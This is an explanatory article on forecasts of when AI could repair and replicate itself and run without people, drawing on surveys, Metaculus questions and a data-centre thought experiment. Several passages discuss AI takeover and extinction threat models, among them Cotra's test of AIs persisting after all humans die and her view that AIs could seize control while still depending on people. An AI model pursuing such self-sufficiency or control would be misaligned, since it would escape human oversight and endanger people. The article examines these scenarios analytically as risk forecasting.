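# When could AI systems match human robustness, self-repair and self-replication?

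## What would it mean for AI to match human robustness, self-repair and self-replication?

Robustness, self-repair and self-replication let living things persist. A person can keep working in an unfamiliar place, recover from a wound or an illness, and raise children who can do the same. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have parts of these abilities. For example, a program is easy to copy from one computer to another, but no AI system can build the computer it runs on.

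Comparing people with AI requires care because an AI system has several layers, and an ability that exists in one layer may be missing from another. The program is mostly a very large file of numbers, which developers set through training. It runs on specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), in servers in a data centre. The data centre depends on power plants, mines, chip factories, transport and the people who run them. All of this, from the mine to the server, makes up the AI production chain.

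### The three abilities in people and in machines

Robustness means continuing to perform well when conditions change, parts fail or someone tries to cause an error. Reliability is narrower and means how often a system succeeds at a task it is able to do. A translation program that gets 99 out of 100 ordinary letters right is reliable, but it is not robust if it gets far fewer right when the letters are full of slang. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two similarly. Reliability concerns performance under given conditions, while a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including uses nobody anticipated. NIST puts deliberate attacks mainly under resilience and security, but a comparison with people has to include them because people live among others who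 may want to fool them.

Mental robustness is the ability to cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs. A robust traveller can find the station even if she cannot read the signs, and does not hand her passport to a stranger who tells her a plausible story. An AI model needs this ability when a question is unlike anything in its training data, or when a web page contains text that someone wrote to mislead it.

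Physical robustness is the ability to survive wear, damage and weather. In a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out that a human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years in a wide range of situations. He contrasted it with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. AI models also depend on physical hardware, so even a model that nobody can trick stops working when the cooling in its data centre fails.

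Self-repair means detecting and fixing one's own faults, in software or hardware, without human help. A cut finger heals by itself. The nearest equivalent for a program is restarting from a saved copy or moving its work off a faulty server. For hardware, something has to mend or replace the broken part. NIST defines resilience as the ability to return to normal after an unexpected setback, regardless of who does the restoring. A data centre can therefore be highly resilient but almost unable to repair itself, because technicians do the repairs.

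Self-replication also has two forms. In software copying, an AI system gets another copy of its program running on computers that already exist. In physical self-replication, machines produce more machines of their own kind, including all the parts, without human labour. Yamakawa (2024) makes the same distinction in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, noting that AI can duplicate its software almost independently of any particular machine but must have machines to run on. He lists 21 technologies that AI would need in order to maintain itself, including self-diagnosis, spare parts, energy supply and the management of ageing hardware. He developed the list partly through conversations with ChatGPT and used chatbots to rate how hard each item would be, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence about dates. Researchers use the word "closure" for the share of parts, materials, energy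 and know-how that a replicating system can supply for itself.

No single person passes a strict version of these tests either. People need doctors, farmers and a partner to have children with, and they learn most of what they know from others. A human population can sustain and reproduce itself, so the fair comparison is with a population of AI systems together with the machines that support it.

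### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

Cotra used that population as her unit of analysis in a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. By "indefinitely" she means until growth approaches hard physical limits.

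The definition requires all three abilities. To avoid powering down, the AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the equipment they run on, probably by operating large numbers of robots. To multiply, they might begin by making their programs more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once these savings ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct more buildings and power stations. They would also need to be robust, because conditions would change as they did this. Cotra mentions shortages of raw materials, heat and pollution from the AIs' own industry, and geomagnetic storms.

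Cotra chose the milestone partly because it is easier to picture than phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks", and partly because it bears on human extinction. AIs that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would not survive either. AI Impacts, a research group, made the same argument in an earlier post. It added that an AI would have to practise running a power grid or a chip factory before it could count on being able to, and that people could detect this practice much more easily than hidden motives. Neither argument is much reassurance about disasters short of extinction. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for some physical work.

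Cotra's test depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose AI systems could run every power station through robots, but utilities still employ people and nobody has built the robots. If everyone then died, the AIs might not be able to build and deploy robots fast enough to save the grid, so they would probably fail the test. She regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage, since she expects companies to automate the chain quickly once they can. But a late date could reflect either a technical obstacle or just slow investment.

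Nobody will run the experiment, either, and Cotra expects a period in which people still do scattered jobs throughout the chain and no one can tell how replaceable they are. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, she offers a finer scale based on how much output a sector would lose if its human workers vanished. Farming would lose 100%, because tractors and harvesters make farmers more productive but sit idle without them. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which the loss first falls below 100%, so that machines alone produce something, however badly. "Parity" arrives when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people. "Supremacy" arrives when output would rise if the people left, which is well beyond bare self-sufficiency.

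### An illustration: one data centre after its staff leave

The following story is an illustration, and no such event has taken place. Its numbers come from real installations.

Suppose a data centre has 63 servers with eight GPUs each, the size of the cluster in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). One training job runs on 60 of the servers, and the other three are spares. The staff then leave permanently, while grid power, the network and the outside world continue as before.

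The first fault is a memory error that kills part of the training program but leaves the chip usable. Software restarts the job from its last saved state without help from staff. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovery from such faults, cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which a restart on the same hardware cleared 22.7% of failures. Next, a GPU loses its connection to its server, and software replaces the server with a spare. The data centre has used up a machine that people bought and installed rather than repairing the faulty one, and it has two spares left.

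Some faults persist after a restart. In the real cluster, automatic retries got training going again in four of twelve cases. In one of the failures, the software retried 30 times in a row while the underlying problem remained. On another occasion, servers stayed out of use for hours after a hardware replacement because nobody had renewed the GPU licences. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes chips at Meta that produced wrong numbers without crashing. Engineers traced 37 interruptions from such numerical errors to seven machines, and finding a cause took from several hours to several days.

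A capable AI agent with the right passwords might take over much of this diagnosis and paperwork, since little of it requires hands, but swapping a dead server does. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate applies to whole servers, the imaginary data centre has between one and three failures a month. If half of those need a technician and so are permanent, the fourth such loss will leave fewer than 60 working servers after roughly two and a half to six months.

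The original job can no longer run, but the servers that still work could take on a smaller one, so capacity shrinks gradually and perhaps slowly. Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel tube filled with dry nitrogen and left them on the seabed off Orkney for two years. They failed at one-eighth the rate of servers on land, perhaps because there was less corrosion and no one to jostle the parts. Under that design, servers that fail early stay switched off, and operators replace the whole set about every five years. Hardware can evidently run for a long time without anyone maintaining it, provided that a grid supplies power and a factory supplies the next set.

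Robots could do the repairs in the imaginary building, but they would still need spare parts. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) estimates that an uncrewed data centre in orbit would need about 400 maintenance operations a year for each megawatt of computing, most of them planned replacements, and around 6.6 tonnes of supplies from Earth. These figures come from a design study, since nobody has operated such a station. In the abandoned building, the robots would eventually run out of spare chips, and AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. Once the last spares wore out, the data centre would need a chip factory, along with the factory's suppliers and the knowledge that its engineers pass on through apprenticeship and seldom write down.

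If everyone disappeared, as in Cotra's test, and not just the building's staff, electricity would probably fail first, because people run the power stations. Most data centres keep diesel generators for such failures, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). An industry standard reported in the trade magazine Mission Critical requires enough fuel for at least 12 hours. Once the grid had failed and the diesel had run out, the servers would stop, even with spare chips still in stock.

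The number of people who sustain AI depends on how much of the production chain one counts. Industry representatives told JLARC, the audit body of Virginia's legislature, that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI across the whole chain. She would like someone to map the chain, count the people and track how the number changes.

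### How to read a forecast

Forecasters usually express their views on such milestones as the probability that the milestone will have been reached by a given date. A forecaster's median is the date by which that probability reaches 50%, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates by which it reaches 25% and 75%. The further apart the quartiles are, the less certain the forecaster is. A range reported from a survey may instead show how much respondents' answers differ. Respondents could give similar medians even if each of them was very uncertain.

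A headline that read "expert expects self-sufficient AI in 50 years" would leave out nearly all of Lee's forecast. He gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years, put his median at 50 years, and thought there was a 10–20% chance that it would never happen. That puts more than 40% of his probability between 20 and 50 years from now, and another 30–40% later than that. His lower quartile must fall between years 20 and 50, but his upper quartile could be very distant, since the total never rises above 80–90%. His forecast has no average date, because "never" can't be averaged.

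A conditional forecast gives the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. If Lee's chance of "never" is 15%, then his 50% probability of self-sufficient AI by year 50 becomes 0.50 ÷ 0.85, or about 59%, assuming it arrives at some point. His median under that condition is earlier than 50 years, although his beliefs have not changed. Conditions matter even more when a milestone has several requirements. Cotra asked Lee to suppose that AI minds became good enough within ten years, and then to consider whether there would be enough robot bodies for them. With invented numbers, if the minds have a 60% chance of arriving in time, and enough robots have a 30% chance given the minds, then the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, so quoting the 30% alone would overstate the forecast considerably.

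The wording of the milestone can change a forecast date as much as evidence can. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median estimate. Much of the difference depends on whether the technology must be feasible or in use. Surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both count as reached once the technology is feasible, even if employers haven't adopted it. Self-sufficient AI counts only once the machines are in place. Cotra doubts that adoption within the AI industry would lag capability by more than a couple of years. Lee expects it to take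 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the relevant human characteristics to the required hundred million or more affordable, repairable ones.

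## What dates do surveys and forecasting panels give?

No survey appears to have asked experts when AI systems will be able to repair themselves or build more of themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), the largest survey of AI researchers, covers 39 tasks and four occupations. The physical ones include folding laundry, assembling LEGO, wiring a house, driving a truck and performing surgery. Two software tasks, patching a security flaw and retraining a language model, resemble self-repair, but neither requires a system to notice and fix its own faults.

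Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has asked questions closer to this topic. *AI Benchmarks Series*, a March 2024 post by christian, announced a set of Metaculus questions that included how well AI agents would be able to replicate autonomously. This kind of replication means copying software, which needs no factory. Metaculus also asks when commercial robots will be able to build a personal computer on their own. A robot could do this with parts that people had manufactured, so the question covers only the last and easiest step of making a computer.

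Most of the available dates therefore come from broader questions about machines that can do all work, or all mental work. These are imperfect substitutes. Machines that could do every task could also mine quartz, make chips and mend robots, so the broadest milestones imply that self-repair and physical self-replication are feasible. Both could become feasible earlier, since machines don't have to write hit songs or work for less than humans to repair and copy themselves. Self-sufficient AI in Cotra's sense could come later than these milestones, because somebody has to build and install the machines.

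### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts ran its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* in October 2023, after similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. It wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered them $50 each. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working email addresses. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

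The researchers asked different respondents about overall human-level performance in two ways. One group of 1,714 gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the question defined in terms of "every task". The other 774 respondents gave dates for full automation of labour (FAOL), which requires "all occupations" to be "fully automatable". Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

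The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. FAOL did not reach 10% until 2037, or 50% until 2116. FAOL also came out much later in both earlier surveys:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's pairs, giving a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100%, and then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to reaching the milestone by year t, the group forecast is F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n. The headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 0.5, which may not be any respondent's own median. For example, if one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2050 and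 another gives it 10%, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2050.

Late dates from this method are less reliable than early ones. Every fitted curve eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the answer "never", which Lee's forecast allowed for. Half the respondents gave probabilities only for set horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their curves are extrapolated beyond about 2073.

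The other half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years. They gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, or by about 2040, while those who supplied the probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, or by about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. AI Impacts has begun a fourth round of the survey, but the review has no results from it.

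### Why did full automation of labour come out 69 years later?

HLMI covers every task, including physical ones such as laying bricks and repairing pipes, so the gap between the forecasts for HLMI (about 2047) and FAOL (about 2116) can't be read as a gap between mental and physical work. An occupation is either a collection of tasks or one long, complicated task, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or at most shortly afterwards. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know the reason for it.

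Something about the FAOL question led people to give much later dates than a similar group gave for the other question. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since hundreds of people answered each question and it appeared in all three surveys. It doesn't show that individual researchers contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions.

In a preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues suggested that some people might think of physical manipulation when they consider automating occupations, but not when they consider tasks. Some of the gap between the two forecasts could then reflect a real expectation that robots will lag. But respondents didn't always place physical work later than mental work. They expected machines to be capable of truck driving by around the mid-2030s, and they placed AI research, which needs no robot body, later than any of the 39 tasks.

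A delay of 69 years also fits poorly with what respondents expected to happen after HLMI. AI Impacts asked 298 people how likely it was that HLMI, once it existed, would make technology improve dramatically faster, for example ten times faster. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, which would be 2077 if HLMI arrived in 2047. Anyone who held all these views would have to believe that machines would probably be speeding up all of technology by 2077, yet would remain unable to do some jobs for another four decades. A different set of respondents answered this question, so the comparison is only a rough check, but it makes a literal reading of 2116 hard to defend.

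The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing job they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. HLMI also requires machines to do that job's tasks, but respondents weren't prompted to think of such a job before the HLMI question. Asking the same questions about jobs before the HLMI question would be a simple way to test this.

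The words "task" and "job" may have had a similar effect. "Task" can suggest something short and well specified, like the examples in the survey, whereas a job also involves vague responsibilities and decisions about what needs doing. Respondents who read the words this way would expect machines to be able to do every task long before they could do every job, for reasons that have little to do with robots.

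Another difference is that only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question could allow for wars, pandemics or a halt to AI research. But this could explain most of the gap only if they thought it quite likely that such an event would hold back technology for decades, and if they noticed that the assumption was missing even though they never saw the HLMI question.

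Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption, since "full automation of labour" (FAOL) sounds like a description of an economy in which nobody works. Even the April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

There is also good evidence that respondents' broad forecasts had little connection with their narrow ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved earlier by one year on average, while HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and FAOL by 48. Between 2016 and 2023, the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey moved later, while those for HLMI and FAOL moved earlier. The FAOL date was especially unstable, having moved 28 years later between the first two surveys.

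The prompting questions and this general inconsistency probably account for much of the 69-year gap, and a misreading about physical work may have added to it. The published results don't show how much each cause contributed. The 2116 date is therefore better evidence that AI researchers have no settled view about full automation than that they expect robots to take 69 years longer.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

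More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes regular surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting events.

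Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across a wide range of work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI more narrowly than HLMI, leaving out physical work. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An AI system could meet this definition while still relying on people to replace its broken servers.

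The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The condition makes these dates earlier than the experts' unconditional forecast would be. Multiplying by the 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, which puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. This is only a rough estimate because it combines the medians of two separate answers. Even so, it is later than 2047, the date by which researchers in the 2023 survey expected machines to be able to do every task, including physical ones. The panel gave a later date even though its milestone is easier in most respects and its forecasters had seen two and a half more years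 of progress. Who answers and exactly what they are asked seem to affect the date as much as whether physical work counts.

The panel's dates may also be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. Experts in Wave 8 forecast the length of software task that AI could complete by the end of 2026, and a new model reached their forecast range before the survey closed. Both comparisons concern mental work, so they are weaker grounds for moving forecasts about robots earlier.

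The Forecasting Research Institute has also run a wave on robotics, but its account of Wave 8 mentions the robotics wave without giving any of its forecasts. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a ninth wave, in which experts thought an AI-related catastrophe had a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by mid-century. Those figures don't indicate when machines could look after themselves.

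The first wave, in the summer of 2025, included robots in a question that caused some argument. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though they work more slowly than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance. Machines in that scenario also do repetitive precision work in advanced factories, such as handling silicon wafers. The scenarios describe what AI could do, whether or not people have adopted it.

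A critic objected that the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, leaving no option for panellists who expected less. One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario matched best, so the slow one also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. He agreed that the published results should make the "best matching" condition clear.

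The institute made a more serious mistake in reporting the answers. Panellists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030, and the average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. After criticism, the institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

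Even with the correction, the answers give no date for a household robot, because each description combines robots with software, novels and scientific research. A panellist who expected brilliant software but clumsy robots would have had to choose whichever description seemed closest.

### Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus has more specific questions about robots, and its forecasts give the earliest dates. But its users choose which questions to answer, and some of the robot questions have fewer than 20 forecasters. The forecasts also change continually, so they mean little without the date they were recorded.

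The most popular relevant question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), includes a physical test. The requirements for a general AI system include a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, using suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people. In mid-2026 the Metaculus median was 8 November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

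The Metaculus date is about twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI, even though LEAP's definition has no physical part. Much of the difference may come from LEAP's stricter test. Metaculus requires only one successful assembly, so a robot that usually fails could still pass. LEAP requires a system to outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, at a limited cost.

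The Metaculus median also moved from April 2030 in early 2025 to October 2033 in October 2025, then back to late 2030, all within about a year and a half. A similar question about "weakly general" AI had a median of 3 September 2027 in mid-2026. The two questions differ in more than the model-car task, so the three-year gap between them doesn't measure how far robots lag.

Forecasters have become much more confident about cheap robots. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that, before 2030, a company would be selling, for less than $20,000, a general-purpose robot that could learn new tasks from video. By July 2026, the forecast had risen to 74%, based on 112 forecasters. The question's page lists Chinese mass production and the low prices of existing humanoids among the reasons. But complex tasks still require a remote human operator, according to the page, so a low price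 doesn't guarantee that the robot will be much use without people.

Forecasts are later for robots that must work reliably. In late 2025, the Metaculus median for a "reliable and general household robot" was April 2032, with quartiles of March 2029 and December 2037. This median is later than the 2030 deadline in LEAP's slow scenario, but the robots in that scenario can be slower and need help. For a robot on public sale that can change a baby's nappy reliably, safely and without assistance, the Metaculus median was July 2041 and the upper quartile was 2061, though only 18 people had answered. The nine-year gap between the medians would make sense if the hard part is making a robot safe enough to trust with something fragile, a problem that also arises when robots repair delicate equipment.

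In the spring of 2026, 19 forecasters gave a median date of 13 August 2030 for the question about building a personal computer. The question's page lists millimetre-scale work with several components at once as a reason for later success, and standardised parts as a reason for earlier success. A robot with this skill might be able to replace a failed component in a server.

Metaculus also hosts a ten-question series on robotics from the research group Epoch AI, but its index of question series gives no forecasts for them. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* collects comments from professional forecasters about manual jobs. Ľuboš Saloky describes humanoid robots as still experimental, citing their high energy use and cost, low speed and poor dexterity. Yann Riviere points out that replacing seven million workers would take many robots, however capable each one was. The dates above do not account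 for the time needed to build that many robots, beyond any requirement that a robot be on sale.

The table lists the main forecasts and the date of each. The first two assume the milestone will eventually be reached, and the LEAP forecasts assume it will be reached before 2100.

| Milestone | Who answered | When | Median | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues: 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 | Yes, by the wording |
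| FAOL: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues: 774 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 | Yes |
| AGI in non-physical occupations | Forecasting Research Institute: LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 | No |
| AGI in non-physical occupations | Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 | No |
| General AI system, including assembly of a model car | Metaculus: about 1,900 forecasters | Mid-2026 | November 2030 | One demonstration |
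| General-purpose robot for under $20,000 | Metaculus: 112 forecasters | By July 2026 | No median; 74% chance before 2030 | Yes |
| Robot that can build a personal computer | Metaculus: 19 forecasters | Spring 2026 | August 2030 | Yes, assembly only |
| Reliable, general household robot | Metaculus: 53 forecasters | Late 2025 | April 2032 | Yes |
| Robot that can safely change a nappy | Metaculus: 18 forecasters | October 2025 | July 2041 | Yes |

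## How accurate have past forecasts of mental and physical milestones been?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of machines that do all work, but the predicted dates for some narrower milestones have started to arrive. People who follow AI often say that experts expect mental milestones too late and physical ones too early. If so, forecasts about proofs and programs should move earlier and those about robots later, which would lengthen the expected time between AI that outthinks people and AI that can operate without them.

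The AI Impacts surveys allow a fair test because the researchers fixed the milestones in advance. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, in which 352 machine-learning researchers estimated in mid-2016 when AI could do 32 tasks and several jobs. The 2023 survey repeated those tasks and added seven. A task counts as feasible once a leading lab "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to.

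### Mental milestones

The largest error is in mathematics. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when an AI could take a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 27 years, or by 2050, the latest date for any task. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Any doubts about how much the proof owed to recent human work could hardly account for the 24-year gap. The same survey gave a robot that could wire a new house a 50% chance within 17 years, a decade before the mathematics, but the mathematics came first.

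The 2016 respondents' forecasts were at least as inaccurate. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard undergraduate math contest, in about 2050. A lab whose systems can resolve Navier–Stokes could presumably do that now. They also expected AI to produce theorems worthy of top journals in about 2060. That forecast is harder to score because the AI must do this routinely and choose the theorems itself, so one famous proof isn't enough.

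Errors about writing and programming were much smaller. The 2016 forecast for AI writing a good high-school history essay was 2026, and Alexander judged in *Through a Glass Darkly* that AI reached this standard in 2023. He dated simple Python sorting programs to 2021, three years before the forecast of 2024. Some of these errors depend on which respondents are counted. Alexander used only those who supplied years, and their forecast for the essay was 2023, the same year he chose.

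Experts also expected some mental milestones too early. In 2016 they thought AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2019, but it still hadn't in 2023. This may be only weak evidence that the game is hard for AI, since labs don't seem to have put much effort into it.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, graded all 32 tasks as of February 2023. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine to be feasible by then, and he counted ten. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability of each event and what happened:

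BS = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability for task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the task became feasible and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25. The experts got 0.21. If all their forecast dates had been 1.5 times further away, they would have scored 0.26, and if the dates had been 1.5 times closer, 0.29. Over the first six and a half years, the experts' forecasts were not consistently too early or too late.

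Levermore found that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. But the evidence on robotics was very limited. Only three of the tasks needed a robot body, and only one of them, folding laundry, had reached the date by which the experts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do it.

The 2022 survey did worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than its respondents expected and none arrived later. They predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, though it had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT met five of the nine milestones about three months after the survey closed, although the respondents had put them four to ten years away. Those five errors are closer to one error than to five separate ones, because a single product caused them all.

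Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable and would give the same number whenever someone asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. If Alexander is right, a forecast may prove too early or too late mainly because of when the survey took place.

### Laundry, LEGO, trucks and a race

The laundry item, which requires a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee, fits Alexander's suspicion well. In 2016 the experts expected this in about five and a half years, and in 2022 they still expected it to take five. No robot had met the standard by February 2023, so the first forecast was at least a year too early. If none can meet it today, the error is nearly five years.

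The 2016 forecast for assembling any LEGO set from its instructions was late 2024. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which researchers became more optimistic about this task. By 2023 the task had not been achieved, but the forecast date had not yet arrived, and nobody appears to have checked the forecast since. In spring 2026, however, Metaculus forecasters still did not expect a robot that can build a personal computer, a similar job with fewer kinds of parts, until 2030. The LEGO forecast was therefore probably too early as well.

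Survey respondents in 2016 expected AI to be able to drive trucks in 11 years, by 2027. Respondents in 2023 still expected it to take more than ten years, which moves the date past 2033.

The fourth physical item, a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets, does not fit the pattern. The 2016 forecast for it was early 2028. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide the robots throughout (China Today, 2026, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*).

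A year later, a robot called Lightning, made by the smartphone maker Honor, won the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, compared with the human record of about 57 minutes. Caixin's *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026) confirms that Lightning navigated by itself. The survey used a different distance, but at Lightning's average pace a robot would finish 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any human has. In August, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, against Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026).

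The experts' forecast for this physical milestone was about two years too late, and the 2022 respondents' forecast of 2032 was six years too late. But running is a favourable case for robots. Lee notes that dancing and other large movements are fairly easy for them, whereas picking something up without crushing it is hard. A race also doesn't show whether the robot could run again the next day without a mechanic.

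| Milestone | Survey | Date of 50% chance | What happened | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Done in September 2026 | 24 years too late |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Done in 2023 | 3 years too late |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2016 | 2024 | Done in 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | Early 2020 | Done in 2019 | About right |
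| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2016 | 2019 | Not done by early 2023 | At least 3 years too early |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2016 | Early 2022 | Not done by early 2023 | At least 1 year too early |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2016 | Late 2024 | Not done by early 2023 | Probably too early |
| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet due | Probably too early |
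| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 2016 | Early 2028 | Done in April 2026, over a longer distance | 2 years too late |

### From a good prototype to a common machine

Lee's doubts about robots come mostly from two histories he followed as a reporter. Around 2020, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which were boxes on wheels that carried people's lunches at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote an article saying they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, Starship is much bigger, but its robots are still uncommon in most places.

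Lee can't say exactly why. He suspects that Starship had to spend years making the robots more reliable and easier to repair, had to pay people to maintain them, and never earned much from delivering lunches. He doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough.

Self-driving cars have taken far longer. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo, Google's sister company, now runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States.

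Lee attributes the delay to rare failures. He says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and people thought they could work out when it would reach 99.99%. But each remaining failure was rarer and so took more driving to find, and nobody predicted well how long the work would take. Waymo's technology now works, but Lee expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless, because someone has to build the factories and persuade the regulators.

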